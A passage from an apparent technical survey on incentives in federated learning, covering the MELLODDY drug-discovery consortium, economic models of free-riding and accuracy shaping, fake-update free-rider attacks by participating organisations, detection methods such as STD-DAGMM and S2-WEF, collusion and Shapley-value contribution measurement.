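MELLODDY's published design includes no reward for contributing more. Every company received the same trunk, whatever data it contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues discuss contribution scores, which would matter if the partners ever sold the joint model, but these are normally computed from individual updates, which secure aggregation hid. They thought a privacy-preserving method in which participants calculate their own scores might be adapted, but it would need a way to stop participants from lying. Nobody could infer a company's contribution from its gains either, because a large improvement might come from contributing a lot of well-matched data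 or from starting with a weak model.

Joining was unlikely to leave a company with worse models, because for each assay it could compare its own model with the federated ones on separate data and keep whichever did best. In terms of accuracy, this nearly guarantees individual rationality, meaning that no company is worse off for joining, but it doesn't account for staff time or the risk of a leak.

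Public money reduced the cost of joining. The EU contributed €8.0 million of the project's €18.4 million budget. All of the EU's share went to Owkin and five other technology and academic partners, according to the *Project "MELLODDY" data sheet* on Opendata, web and dolomites, a site that republishes EU records. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* reports that the drug companies put in about €10 million. The EU therefore helped pay for the platform, which each company might have been unwilling to build for its rivals, but did not pay any of them for data. Owkin had its own reasons to make the project work. The March 2022 slides *We are Owkin* (Galtier, 2022) list proof that the technology works and a larger network of potential customers among the benefits to Owkin.

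Membership was also fixed. The consortium stopped taking enquiries from new partners, according to the project's slides, *Machine Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug Discovery*. No outsider could wait for the others to prove the method and then join for the last run. The same ten companies trained together once a year for three years, and each depended on the others to keep going, since a mistake by one could mean repeated work for all.

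The companies seem to have contributed substantially. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report on the EU's research website, states that all ten entered "the better part" of their accumulated discovery data. This is the consortium's own description, and the companies could not check it against one another's records because of the project's privacy design.

### After the project

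The project ended in May 2022. Each company kept its models, which combined the common trunk with the company's own head, and all ten planned to use them in their research. The trunk stayed within the consortium, but much of the software became public, including the programs for preparing data and training the models. Owkin also released Substra, the federated learning software the platform was built on, and the Linux Foundation now hosts Substra.

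From the start, the consortium had promised a paid service to give the rest of the industry access to the technology. When the project closed, the partners were still discussing how to continue, and they expected new activities to begin in 2023. If customers had paid for the service, the ten founders would have had to decide how to divide the income, although nobody had measured what each company contributed. They had been able to leave that question open during the project.

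Apheris uses the same split model in a network where five drug companies train a common trunk and private heads on pharmacokinetic and toxicity data. Unlike MELLODDY, the network accepts new members, and it checks the quality of contributions before training starts. All five companies' models improved, according to Apheris' *ADMET Network*.

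## Why participants contribute too little: an economic model

MELLODDY gave all ten companies the same trunk, regardless of how much data each had contributed. In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) modelled how self-interested participants would act on such terms if each had to pay for its own data. In their model, the whole group collects no more data than its lowest-cost member would have collected alone. They also designed a rule to prevent this by rewarding participants with model accuracy instead of money.

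The running example is self-driving cars. Somebody has to drive a car to collect each data point. Better models could prevent accidents, so a government might require manufacturers to share their driving data. But the manufacturers could then drive less and rely on one another's data, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

### How much one participant collects alone

Let *a(m)* be the accuracy of a model trained on *m* data points. More data makes the model more accurate, but each extra point helps less than the one before. Each point also costs the participant *c*, which can include wages, labelling and the risk of a leak. Costs are in the same units as accuracy, so the participant's utility, or net benefit, is

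$$u(m) = a(m) - cm.$$

The participant keeps collecting while the next point raises accuracy by more than *c*, and stops when the gain has fallen to *c*. To get exact amounts, Karimireddy and colleagues use a simplified version of a standard result in learning theory:

$$a(m) = a_{\text{opt}} - 2\sqrt{k/m}.$$

Here *a*<sub>opt</sub> is the accuracy that unlimited data would give, and *k* measures how difficult the problem is. If the formula gives a negative number, accuracy counts as zero.

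Suppose *a*<sub>opt</sub> is 0.95, *k* is 1 and *c* is 0.00001, so that 1,000 points cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. The best amount, *m*\*, is where the slope of the accuracy curve equals the cost:

$$a'(m) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{m^{3/2}} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m^* = \left(\frac{k}{c^2}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2{,}154.$$

With 2,154 data points, accuracy is 0.907 and cost is 0.022, so utility is 0.885. Another 1,000 points would cost 0.010 but raise accuracy by only about 0.0075.

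A participant whose points cost twice as much would stop at 1,357. If the cost is above *a*<sub>opt</sub>³/(27*k*), about 0.032 in this example, even the best amount of data costs more than the model is worth, and the participant collects nothing. The model is useless with fewer than 4*k*/*a*<sub>opt</sub>² points. (The paper misprints both thresholds, but these versions follow from its own formula for utility.)

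### When everyone receives the joint model

Suppose manufacturers A and B pool their data, and both receive the model trained on the total. A's points cost 0.00001 each and B's cost 0.00002. If B contributes the 1,357 points it would have collected alone, A needs to add only 797 to reach 2,154, the total at which A stops collecting. But with 2,154 points in the pool, each of B's last points adds only 0.00001 to accuracy and costs B 0.00002. B cuts back and A makes up the difference, until B contributes nothing and A collects all 2,154.

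The argument works for any number of participants. If the total were below 2,154 data points, the participant with the lowest cost would gain by adding data. If it were higher, every contributor would gain by removing some. At 2,154, every contributor except the one with the lowest cost would still gain by cutting back, which Karimireddy and colleagues call "catastrophic free-riding". If several participants share the lowest cost, they can divide the work in any way without changing the total. For example, ten participants with equal costs might collect about 215 points each. If nobody would have tackled the problem alone, the group collects nothing.

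Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) reach a similar result in *FACT or Fiction*, but start from the speed at which training converges. In their model, each data point that the others contribute lets a participant drop one of its own. In *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too*, Doshi, Kesari and colleagues (2025) ran standard federated averaging with simulated participants who withhold data when doing so benefits them, and the joint model became significantly worse.

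In a simulation in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), five participants could adjust how much data they used from round to round. Three settled at their maximum and two at their minimum. This resembles the theorem's split between contributors and free-riders, but it is weak evidence for it because the simulation assumed that the benefit and cost of data both rise linearly, which seldom gives a participant a reason to choose an amount in between.

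The theorem seems to conflict with MELLODDY, whose companies apparently entered most of their data without any reward. One explanation is that the theorem assumes that each participant can collect as much new data as it likes at a constant cost. The drug companies each had a limited stock of data from tests they had already run, so they bore only the cost of preparing it and the risk of a leak.

Suppose each of ten participants holds 10,000 points, and contributing a point costs 0.00000001. At that cost, a single participant would want about 215,000 points, but the whole group has only 100,000. Every point therefore adds more to accuracy than it costs, and all ten contribute everything they have. Free-riding begins only when the group could supply more data than any one member would pay for. This makes it a greater danger in projects that need expensive new data than in those that pool existing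 records, unless a leak would be very costly.

### Accuracy shaping

Accuracy shaping makes the quality of the model that a participant receives depend on how much data it contributed. The coordinator announces the rule before anybody collects data. A participant that contributes *m<sub>i</sub>* points then receives a model with accuracy

$$\begin{cases} a(m_i) & \text{if } m_i \le m_i^* \\ a(m_i^*) + (c_i + \varepsilon)(m_i - m_i^*) & \text{if } m_i^* \le m_i \le m_i^{\max} \\ a(\text{total data}) & \text{if } m_i \ge m_i^{\max}, \end{cases}$$

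where *m<sub>i</sub>*\* is the amount it would collect alone, *c<sub>i</sub>* is its cost per point and ε is a very small bonus.

In the earlier example of ten equal participants, one that contributes 2,154 points or fewer gets a model no better than it could have trained alone. It would collect that much data anyway, so the coordinator doesn't need to reward it.

After 2,154 points, each further point would raise a participant's accuracy by less than it costs if the participant used only its own data. The coordinator uses the other participants' data to make up the difference, so that each further point raises accuracy by slightly more than the 0.00001 it costs. A participant with 3,154 points receives an accuracy of 0.917, compared with 0.914 from its own data alone.

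A participant's contribution stops rising when its accuracy reaches that of the joint model, because the coordinator has no better model to offer. With ten participants, this happens at about 5,620 data points each, or about 56,200 in total, with an accuracy of 0.942. The benefit of one more data point would then be less than a hundredth of its cost.

Accuracy shaping collects as much data as any rule can without leaving a participant worse off than it would be alone. A participant with 2,154 points must receive a reward of at least 0.907, or it would do better by leaving. As it collects more data, its reward must rise at least as fast as its costs, or it will stop collecting. The reward is also limited by what the joint model can provide. Accuracy shaping raises the reward only as fast as needed to keep the participant collecting, so the participant contributes the most data before the reward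 reaches that limit.

At this equilibrium, everyone contributes 5,620 points and receives the full joint model, so the coordinator never has to carry out its threat to give out weaker models. But the threat works only if participants believe it. Once the data are in, giving a hospital a worse model helps nobody and may harm its patients, so a coordinator might be tempted to give it the full model anyway. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the coordinator always follows the published rule. The coordinator also needs a practical way to weaken a model by a chosen amount.

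### Problems that nobody would tackle alone

Accuracy shaping can also get participants to solve a problem that is too expensive for any of them to solve alone. Suppose the cost per point stays at 0.00001 but the difficulty, *k*, rises from 1 to 4,000. The best a participant could do alone is to collect about 34,200 points, at a cost of 0.342, for a model with an accuracy of only 0.266. It would rather do nothing, and under standard sharing so would everyone else.

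With accuracy shaping, ten participants collect about 80,900 points each and get a model with an accuracy of 0.809. In effect they share the cost of each point, so the problem can be solved at up to ten times the highest cost per point that was possible for one participant. Karimireddy and colleagues simulated 10,000 participants at a cost of 0.1 per point, using a more exact accuracy curve. None of the participants would have collected any data alone. Under their rule, the total amount of data grew in proportion to the number of participants and hardly depended on how difficult the problem was.

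The model has a second equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. If nine participants contribute no data, the coordinator has nothing to reward the tenth with. The paper considers this outcome unlikely in practice because participants get less utility from it. But in the example, contributing 80,900 points reduces each participant's utility by 0.809, which is as much as the accuracy it receives adds. Its utility is therefore zero apart from the small bonus, and it has almost no reason to prefer the equilibrium in which participants contribute. More convincingly, the paper also suggests that the platform can commit to contributing some data itself, so that there is something to share from the start.

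### Who benefits from the extra data

In the original example, too, accuracy shaping leaves participants no better off than training alone, although it produces 26 times as much data as standard sharing. Each participant's accuracy rises only as fast as its costs, so its utility stays at 0.885.

| Arrangement for ten equal participants | Points each | Total points | Accuracy | Utility each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
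| Each trains alone | 2,154 | not pooled | 0.907 | 0.885 |
| Standard sharing, work split equally | 215 | 2,154 | 0.907 | 0.905 |
| Best for the ten together | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Accuracy shaping | 5,620 | 56,200 | 0.942 | 0.885 |

The participants would be better off with the free-riding that accuracy shaping is meant to prevent. Under standard sharing, even a participant that collected all 2,154 points itself would have a utility of 0.885, and the other nine would have 0.907. They would do best by agreeing to collect 1,000 points each. An extra point improves the model for all ten, so the group benefits from collecting more until a point adds only a tenth of its cost to accuracy, which happens at a total of 10,000 points.

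Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that participants receive none of the surplus under this form of accuracy shaping. The surplus goes into making the model more accurate, which benefits the people who use it. That is a sensible aim for a government that wants safer cars, but a consortium that writes its own rules would have little reason to choose this method.

Other rules can also lead participants to collect too much data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) studies a rule that pays each participant its Shapley value, which is the amount it adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. This average includes small groups with little data, where an extra data point is worth more than in the full group. The rule therefore overpays for data, and some participants contribute more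 than is best for the group.

Under accuracy shaping, participants with lower costs must contribute more data before they are rewarded, and then gain less per point, but they still end up with higher utility. A participant whose points cost 0.00001 each gets no reward until it has contributed 2,154 points, and then gains 0.01 in accuracy per 1,000 points. One whose points cost twice as much starts earning at 1,357 points and gains 0.02 per 1,000. The low-cost participant's utility is 0.885, compared with 0.869 for the other, so participants still have an incentive to find cheaper ways of collecting data.

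Because the reward barely exceeds the cost, a small error in estimating costs can make the rule fail. If a point actually costs 0.000011, 10% more than the coordinator thinks, the participant loses a little on every point after 2,154, so it stops at about 2,020 instead of 5,620. The coordinator can guard against this by offering a larger bonus. If accuracy rises 20% faster than the estimated cost, each of the ten participants contributes 5,000 points, and its utility is 0.891 if the estimate was right. The coordinator gets about a ninth less data, but the rule still works when the estimate is slightly off, and participants are slightly better off than they would be alone.

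### When the coordinator does not know the costs

The basic rule assumes the coordinator knows each participant's cost or can check it. This is plausible for driving a car or labelling a photograph, but a drug company's cost of running a test may be a trade secret, and the company would gain by exaggerating it. If one of the ten participants claimed a cost of 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, it would start earning sooner and earn twice as much per point. It would receive the full joint model after about 3,640 points, and its utility would rise from 0.885 to 0.905.

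Karimireddy and colleagues extend their rule to a simple case where each participant's cost is either low or high and the coordinator knows only the probabilities. Everyone faces the same reward curve. As a participant contributes more, the accuracy of the model it receives first rises just fast enough to cover the high cost, then more slowly, just fast enough to cover the low one. High-cost participants stop where the curve bends, and low-cost participants continue until they get the full model.

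Suppose each participant's cost is equally likely to be 0.00001 or 0.00002, and five of the ten participants have the higher cost. The high-cost participants stop at 1,680 points and receive an accuracy of 0.902. The low-cost participants contribute about 5,400 points and receive the joint model, with an accuracy of 0.939.

Here the coordinator does carry out its threat to withhold the full model from high-cost participants, even though they have done nothing wrong. If it gave them the full model for the smaller contribution that suits their costs, low-cost participants would pretend to have high costs. When low costs are rare enough, the best rule also leaves low-cost participants with some extra utility, which economists call an information rent.

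### Different data and different needs

Karimireddy and colleagues treat all data points as equally valuable, whichever participant supplies them, and name this as a significant limitation. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) analysed what happens when it matters who supplies the data.

Suppose two hospitals each need a model that recognises two kinds of tumour, and one labelled record of each kind is enough to train it. At the first hospital, 98% of the tumours are of kind A and 2% are of kind B. At the second, the proportions are reversed. If each hospital labels one record, there is a 96% chance that the two records cover both kinds. If the second hospital contributes nothing, the first must label 149 records to be 95% sure of including a tumour of kind B. Both situations are equilibria if the hospitals require only 95% certainty,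 but the one in which only the first hospital contributes takes about 75 times as many labelled records.

Coordinating on the better equilibrium doesn't always solve the problem. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even the least burdensome equilibrium can be arbitrarily many times more burdensome than full cooperation. In some cases no set of fixed contributions is stable, because at least one participant always wants to change how much it contributes.

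*Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution* (Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts accuracy shaping to participants that have different kinds of data and different limits on the accuracy they could reach. Under its rule, called RealFM, the data stay with the participants. A participant that contributes no more data than it would have used alone still gets a model no better than its own. If it contributes more, it gets a more accurate model and money, which the coordinator pays out of its earnings from the model.

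RealFM also changes what accuracy is worth. The original model values every percentage point equally, but an improvement from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while one from 48% to 49% hardly changes it. One of the value functions that Bornstein and colleagues propose is

$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2} - 1.$$

With this function, going from 98% to 99% is worth 7,500 and going from 48% to 49% is worth about 0.15.

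In experiments with 16 participants and two standard image datasets, RealFM sometimes produced at least 10,000 times as much data as a federated version of the original rule. Much of this difference probably comes from the value function, which makes participants care so much about the last few percentage points of accuracy that they would collect far more data even when training alone, as the paper shows.

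RealFM's guarantees also require the joint model to be more accurate than any participant's own. This may not hold for a participant whose data are very unlike the others', such as a hospital that mainly treats a rare disease. *Incentives in Federated Learning* (Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also allows participants' data to differ, but it aims to maximise their welfare instead of the amount of data, using payments between participants.

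### Losses along the way

These models compare a participant's position at the final equilibrium with what it could have achieved alone. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) instead adds up gains and losses round by round, in simulations of the payment rule that Murhekar and colleagues designed. After 200 rounds, 79% to 100% of participants had lost more than they had gained compared with training alone.

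The comparison is harsh on the joint model, because it starts from random parameters while the participant's own model is already trained, and the cost of that training is ignored. An organisation that will only use the finished joint model may not care how accurate it was in round 50. The losses matter more when a project lasts for years and participants can leave before they benefit.

Letting participants reduce their contributions whenever their losses reached a limit made matters worse. When the limit was tight, contributions fell to zero in 56 of 57 runs. Meghrazi and colleagues had more success with a grace period, announced in advance, during which no limit applies. They also gave each participant a private final layer, similar to MELLODDY's private heads. On one set of images, divided so that participants had very different data, participants did at least as well as they would have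 alone in 88% of cases after the grace period, compared with 14% without these changes. On an easier set the figure was only 43%, because some participants were already almost perfect on their own and had little to gain.

### The coordinator must see the data

In the model of Karimireddy and colleagues, participants send their data points to the coordinator, which can count them. Federated learning is meant to avoid sharing data this way, so the coordinator has to trust the record counts that participants report. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the data stay private, the rule also needs a way to stop participants from submitting fake data points.

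RealFM keeps the data private but relies on each participant to report how many data points it used, what they cost and how much it values accuracy. Bornstein and colleagues later warned that both rules lose their guarantee against free-riding if participants lie. Their system, FACT, uses penalties and a competition to make participants report their costs truthfully, but it does not cover malicious updates. In their comparison, Doshi and colleagues note that accuracy shaping relies on participants to report both their contributions and their costs, but does not make honesty their best strategy.

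Participants have a considerable incentive to lie about how much data they contribute. Suppose nine of the ten participants contribute 5,620 points each, and the tenth reports 5,620 but uses none. It receives the full joint model at no cost, raising its utility from 0.885 to 0.941. The model's accuracy falls from 0.9416 to 0.9411, too little for the others to notice. If the coordinator believes every report, anyone can get the full model by claiming enough data. The rule then works like standard sharing, and the total contribution falls back to 2,154 points.

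## Participants who send fake updates

A participant that claims 5,620 data points and uses none still has to send the coordinator an update in every round. It can make one up from the models it has already received, with almost no computation. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to describe such attacks and looked for ways to detect them. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training can succeed despite the fake updates, so the free-rider gets the trained model.

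A participant might send fake updates because it has no suitable records, worries about the privacy of those it has, or wants to save on computing. It could also train on an unrelated dataset, but Lin and colleagues thought a coordinator with its own test data would easily notice the poor result, so they concentrated on updates that involve no training.

### How to fake an update

The simplest way to fake an update is to return the received model unchanged, which Fraboni and colleagues call plain free-riding. The update is then zero for every parameter, so a coordinator that can see individual updates will spot it immediately.

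A disguised free-rider adds random noise to the received model. Honest updates are also partly random, because each training step uses a random selection of records. This randomness often shrinks as the model improves, so the added noise has to shrink too if the fake is to be convincing. The free-riders that Fraboni and colleagues simulated had no data from which to estimate the right amount of noise. Instead, they measured how much the joint model changed in the first round, drew noise with the same spread, and reduced it over time, in one version by dividing it by the round number.

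Lin and colleagues proposed a third method, replaying the joint model's last change. If a parameter of the joint model went from 2.0 to 2.5 in the previous round, the free-rider sends +0.5. This is the average of everybody's updates from that round, so it has a realistic size and direction. However, two free-riders using this method will send identical updates, which reveals that they are faking them. Each can add a little noise to avoid this.

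### Why training still converges

Let *p* be the free-rider's share of all the records that participants report, *w<sub>t</sub>* the joint model at the start of a round, and *h<sub>t</sub>* the average of the models that the honest participants return. If the free-rider returns *w<sub>t</sub>* unchanged, federated averaging gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1-p)\,h_t + p\,w_t = w_t + (1-p)(h_t - w_t).$$

If free-riders claim a fraction *p* of the records, the joint model still moves in the direction the honest participants chose, but each round it covers only a fraction 1 − *p* of the distance. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and its best value for every honest participant's data is 10. Without a free-rider, the parameter could reach 10 in one round. With a free-rider that claims half the records, it goes to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and has covered 99% of the distance after seven rounds. If free-riders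 claim 90% of the records, covering 99% of the distance takes 44 rounds.

Plain free-riding doesn't change where training settles, even when the honest participants' data differ. In the earlier example of client drift, two hospitals' data pulled a parameter towards 0 and 4, and federated averaging settled at 2. If hospital C joins as a free-rider, claims a third of the records and returns the parameter *w* unchanged, the parameter stops moving when *w* = (0 + 4 + *w*)/3, which again gives *w* = 2.

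But the model then lacks C's data. If C's patients would have pulled the parameter towards 8, honest training by all three would have settled at 4, so free-riding leaves C with a model that fits its own patients less well. The survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* notes that withheld contributions do most damage when participants' data differ, because the joint model then depends on that variety. A hospital with unusual patients therefore has some reason to train honestly, as does a MELLODDY company with unusual assays.

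Replaying the last change slows training less than returning the model unchanged. Suppose the honest participants would move a parameter by 1 in each round, and the free-rider claims to hold half the records. If the free-rider returns the model unchanged, the parameter moves by 0.5 every round. If it replays the last change, it adds half of the previous movement, so the parameter moves by 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and soon by almost 1, and the other participants would hardly notice a slowdown. This resembles momentum, a standard technique in which each training step continues part of the last one.

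### Noise that does not shrink

Random noise has no preferred direction, so on average it does not change where training ends up. If the free-rider keeps adding noise of the same size, though, the joint model never settles. In the simplest case, where the honest participants train all the way to their own best values in each round, the noise adds a variance of

$$\frac{p^2\varphi^2}{1-p^2}$$

to each parameter, where φ is the standard deviation of the free-rider's noise. If the free-rider claims a sixth of the records, the parameter keeps fluctuating by about 0.17φ. If it claims half, the figure is 0.58φ.

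Fraboni and colleagues proved that the extra variation disappears if both the free-rider's noise and the randomness in honest participants' updates shrink to zero. That randomness can persist when the honest participants' data differ, because no single model fits all the data and their updates keep fluctuating. A free-rider that wants to look like the others must then keep adding noise, which makes the model it receives slightly unsteady.

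The disturbance also grows with the number of records the free-rider claims, so a free-rider that only wants a good model should claim few. Under accuracy shaping, it would have an incentive to claim more, because participants that report more records receive a better model.

### Effects on speed and accuracy

Fraboni and colleagues tested their theory with five honest participants and one, five or 45 free-riders. Each free-rider claimed to have as many records as the average honest participant. The tasks were to recognise handwritten digits, classify small photographs, and predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. For the digits, they compared participants who had similar data with participants who each had only some of the digits.

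Honest training on the Shakespeare task, repeated 30 times from different starting points, showed how much accuracy varied by chance. With free-riders, the final accuracy fell within this range, regardless of how many there were or whether they added noise. Five free-riders slowed training slightly. With 45, the training loss fell too slowly to reach its minimum in the available rounds, but accuracy was still similar because it had levelled off early. The other tasks gave similar results.

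*Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, a survey by Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), is more pessimistic and states that free-riders degrade the joint model even though training usually converges. This is compatible with the findings of Fraboni and colleagues if it means that the model is worse than it would have been with the free-riders' data. Their experiments could not measure that loss because they compared the model with one trained by the five honest participants alone.

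Free-riders are hard to catch because many defences in federated learning look for abnormal updates that would damage the model. A free-rider wants the model to be good and sends something close to the model it received.

### Looking for fakes among the updates

Lin and colleagues simulated 100 participants, one of them a free-rider, who trained a small network on handwritten digits. They first tried to detect the free-rider with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on all the updates should rebuild typical ones well and unusual ones badly. But when the free-rider sent very small random numbers, the autoencoder rebuilt its update better than any other participant's. They suggest that numbers so close together are easy to memorise.

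The final method, STD-DAGMM, scores how unusual each update is. The score combines the autoencoder's summary, the size and direction of the rebuilding error, and the standard deviation of the numbers in the update. The standard deviation helps because a replayed update is an average, and averaging evens out the differences between participants. In every test with one free-rider, the method gave the fake update the highest score, including some where most participants had images of only one digit.

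Detection worked less well with 20 free-riders who replayed the last change to the shared model with added noise. No threshold separated all of them from the 80 honest participants, so any threshold would have missed some free-riders or flagged some honest participants. Detection became easier when each participant joined only some of the rounds, as may happen under differential privacy. The last two models a free-rider had received were then several rounds apart, so the difference between them was too large to pass for one honest update.

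Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for traces of the training process instead. In their method, WEF-Defense, each participant also sends a table for one layer of the network, showing how many times each parameter changed by more than the average during local training. Real training produces a variety of counts. A free-rider that makes up only the final result has just one change per parameter to count, so every entry in its table is either zero or the maximum. But participants fill in their own tables, so a more careful free-rider can fake the intermediate steps as well.

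### Free-riders who begin honestly

Organisations may stop contributing halfway through a project, for example when a budget runs out or a partner becomes a competitor. WEF-Defense adds up each participant's tables over all rounds, so early honest work can hide later free-riding. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (Nakamura, 2026) found that two honest rounds at the start were enough to hide many free-riders on the digit task until the end of training.

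His own method, S2-WEF, assesses each round separately. The coordinator has all the past joint models, so it can work out what a replayed update would look like and check whether any participant's table resembles it. It also compares the tables with one another.

Nakamura tested this with ten participants, one of whom began to free-ride in the third round. He measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of free-riders caught with the share of accusations that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. These are the average scores when the free-rider replayed the last change:

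| Task and data | STD-DAGMM | WEF-Defense, each round separately | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, similar data | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Income table, similar data | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds, similar data | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds, different data | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Photographs of 100 kinds, similar data | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Photographs of 100 kinds, different data | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

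STD-DAGMM did far worse here than in the original experiments. This may be partly because it has to learn beforehand what honest updates look like, and Nakamura redistributed the data among the participants after that training. This test is hard but fair for a long project in which the participants' data change.

S2-WEF scored at least 0.90 in 39 of 40 combinations of task, data and attack. It also worked when up to four of the ten participants were free-riding, although it assumes free-riders are always a minority. These results are for known attacks, and Nakamura acknowledges that a participant could train honestly for a while, learn what its real tables look like, and then imitate them.

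### False accusations

When Nakamura ran S2-WEF with no free-riders, it wrongly flagged honest participants in 8.8% of checks on the income table and 9.7% on the photographs in ten categories. With ten participants, that is nearly one honest participant wrongly flagged per round on average. Such errors are likely because one of the method's two tests compares every participant with the highest score in the round, so somebody always fails. The main protection for honest participants is a further requirement that the suspects form a clearly separate group.

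The errors were rarer when there was a real free-rider. When one of ten participants was a free-rider and the participants' data differed, 91% of the accusations were correct on the income table and 96% on the photographs.

Unusual data can also make an honest participant appear to be sending fake updates. The method's lowest score, 0.86, was on the income table when participants had different data. The problem occurred mainly in one of the five runs, in which an honest participant's table happened to resemble the simulated attack.

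Detection can also be unreliable in early rounds. In the tests reported in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026), with one free-rider among five participants, detection was accurate in the middle and later stages of training but weaker at the start, when it occasionally flagged the wrong participant.

In Nakamura's experiments, a false accusation did little harm. The coordinator left the flagged update out of that round's average, and the joint model's accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. Every participant still received the joint model, so real free-riders had no reason to stop. For detection to deter them, a consortium has to penalise the participants it flags, which makes false accusations much more harmful. It could wait until a participant has been flagged many times, which would filter out accidents. But a hospital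 that treats rare diseases has unusual data in every round, so it might be flagged repeatedly.

### Test tasks

The coordinator can check participants without comparing them with one another by setting a task for which it already knows what honest work looks like. *FLET* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the coordinator makes test tasks from reference datasets and mixes them with the real training tasks. Participants cannot tell the two apart, and one that fakes its work on a test has to pay a penalty.

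Suppose faking an update saves a participant 3 units, and one task in ten is a test that always catches a fake. The expected penalty is a tenth of the full penalty, so faking loses more than it saves on average once the full penalty exceeds 30 units. The coordinator doesn't have to examine every update, which saves work in a large federation.

Tests also cost the coordinator money, so if everybody trained honestly, it could save by dropping them. Participants would then have a reason to cheat again. Games like this often have an equilibrium in which both sides act at random, with the coordinator testing some of the time and participants cheating some of the time. Guo and colleagues analyse both these equilibria and ones in which each side sticks to a single choice. In their model, the coordinator can also choose what to reveal about the tasks' requirements, to mislead potential free-riders.

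Test tasks require suitable reference data, which may be scarce in the fields where organisations need federated learning. Ten drug companies, for example, would struggle to find public data similar to the data from their confidential assays. *PVF-FD* (2025) uses a related idea for organisations that hold different information about the same people. The organisations carry out an auxiliary task alongside the main one, and the system checks for free-riders while the data remain encrypted.

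### Detection under secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, which causes problems for all the methods that compare them, as Lin and colleagues recognised. Even plain free-riding becomes hard to detect. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025) combine two earlier methods designed for secure aggregation, one for finding misbehaviour and one for estimating contributions. They report better results than with either method alone.

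The conflict with privacy is especially clear in *FRIDA* (2024), which uses privacy attacks, including membership inference, to detect free-riders, on the reasoning that an update that reveals something about training records must have come from real training. A participant that protects its records better therefore leaves less evidence that it used them.

### Collusion

Lin and colleagues assumed that free-riders act independently. Two free-riders who cooperate can disguise their updates without disturbing the model. One adds random noise and the other subtracts the same noise, so it cancels in the average if they claim the same number of records. Their updates look different from each other, but a coordinator that looks for correlations between participants might notice the opposite noise. *A correlation analysis-based federated learning framework for defending against collusion-free-riding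 attacks* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) bases its defence on correlations of this general kind.

Colluders can also make themselves look normal, because many detectors define normal by what the other participants send. *MoFed-Guard*, a system that learns to recognise misbehaviour in networks of vehicles, scores each participant by how well its update agrees with the others'. In a test with ten participants, some sent updates with a shared bias. These were saboteurs, not free-riders, but the detector has the same weakness against both. A single saboteur had an average agreement score of 0.21, but the average rose to 0.64 with two saboteurs and 0.81 with three, compared with 0.55 for the honest participants. The three saboteurs then received more weight in the joint model than honest participants did.

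In a consortium of ten organisations, three colluders might be subsidiaries of one company. A coordinator can guard against that more easily by checking who owns the participants than by analysing their updates.

### Real training on too little data

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes free-riders who have no data or computing power from "selfish" ones who have both but withhold them. The methods above can detect either kind if they send fake updates, but not a participant that trains honestly on a small part of its data, such as a hospital that uses 100 of its 1,000 records.

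A hospital that holds 1,000 patient records but trains on only 100 still sends a genuine update computed from real patient data, and it can pass a test task by doing the work. If it reports having 100 records, its update is identical to the one an honest hospital with only those 100 records would send. No analysis of the update can therefore reveal that the hospital withheld the other 900.

The same problem arises with data quality. A drug company could train on its rough screening results and leave out its careful measurements. Its updates would look like those of a company that had only rough results.

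Better detection of fake updates may even encourage participants to train on only a small part of their data. Nakamura argues that convincing fakes can take so much computing that honest participation becomes the more rational choice. That holds if computing is the main burden, as it may be for a phone. For a hospital or a drug company, collecting the data and risking a leak are larger burdens, and it can avoid most of both by training on a small sample. A consortium that detects every fake update can still end up with participants who each contribute only a tenth of their data.

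## Measuring contributions and rewarding them with better models

Detectors of fake updates cannot catch a hospital that trains on only 100 of its 1,000 records, but the coordinator can measure how much the hospital's update improves the joint model and base the reward on that. If the other 900 records would have improved the model further, the hospital gets a smaller reward by withholding them.

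Measuring how much each participant improves the model is difficult because it depends on what the others have already contributed. Most methods divide the credit using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from any joint venture.

### The Shapley value

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model on all their data, and it is 38 percentage points more accurate than a simple baseline. Models trained on only some of the data improve on the baseline by less:

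| Data used | Improvement in points |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 24 |
| A and C | 34 |
| B and C | 34 |
| A, B and C | 38 |

A and B treat similar patients, so B's data add only 4 points to A's. C's patients are different, and its data add 14 points to either A's or B's.

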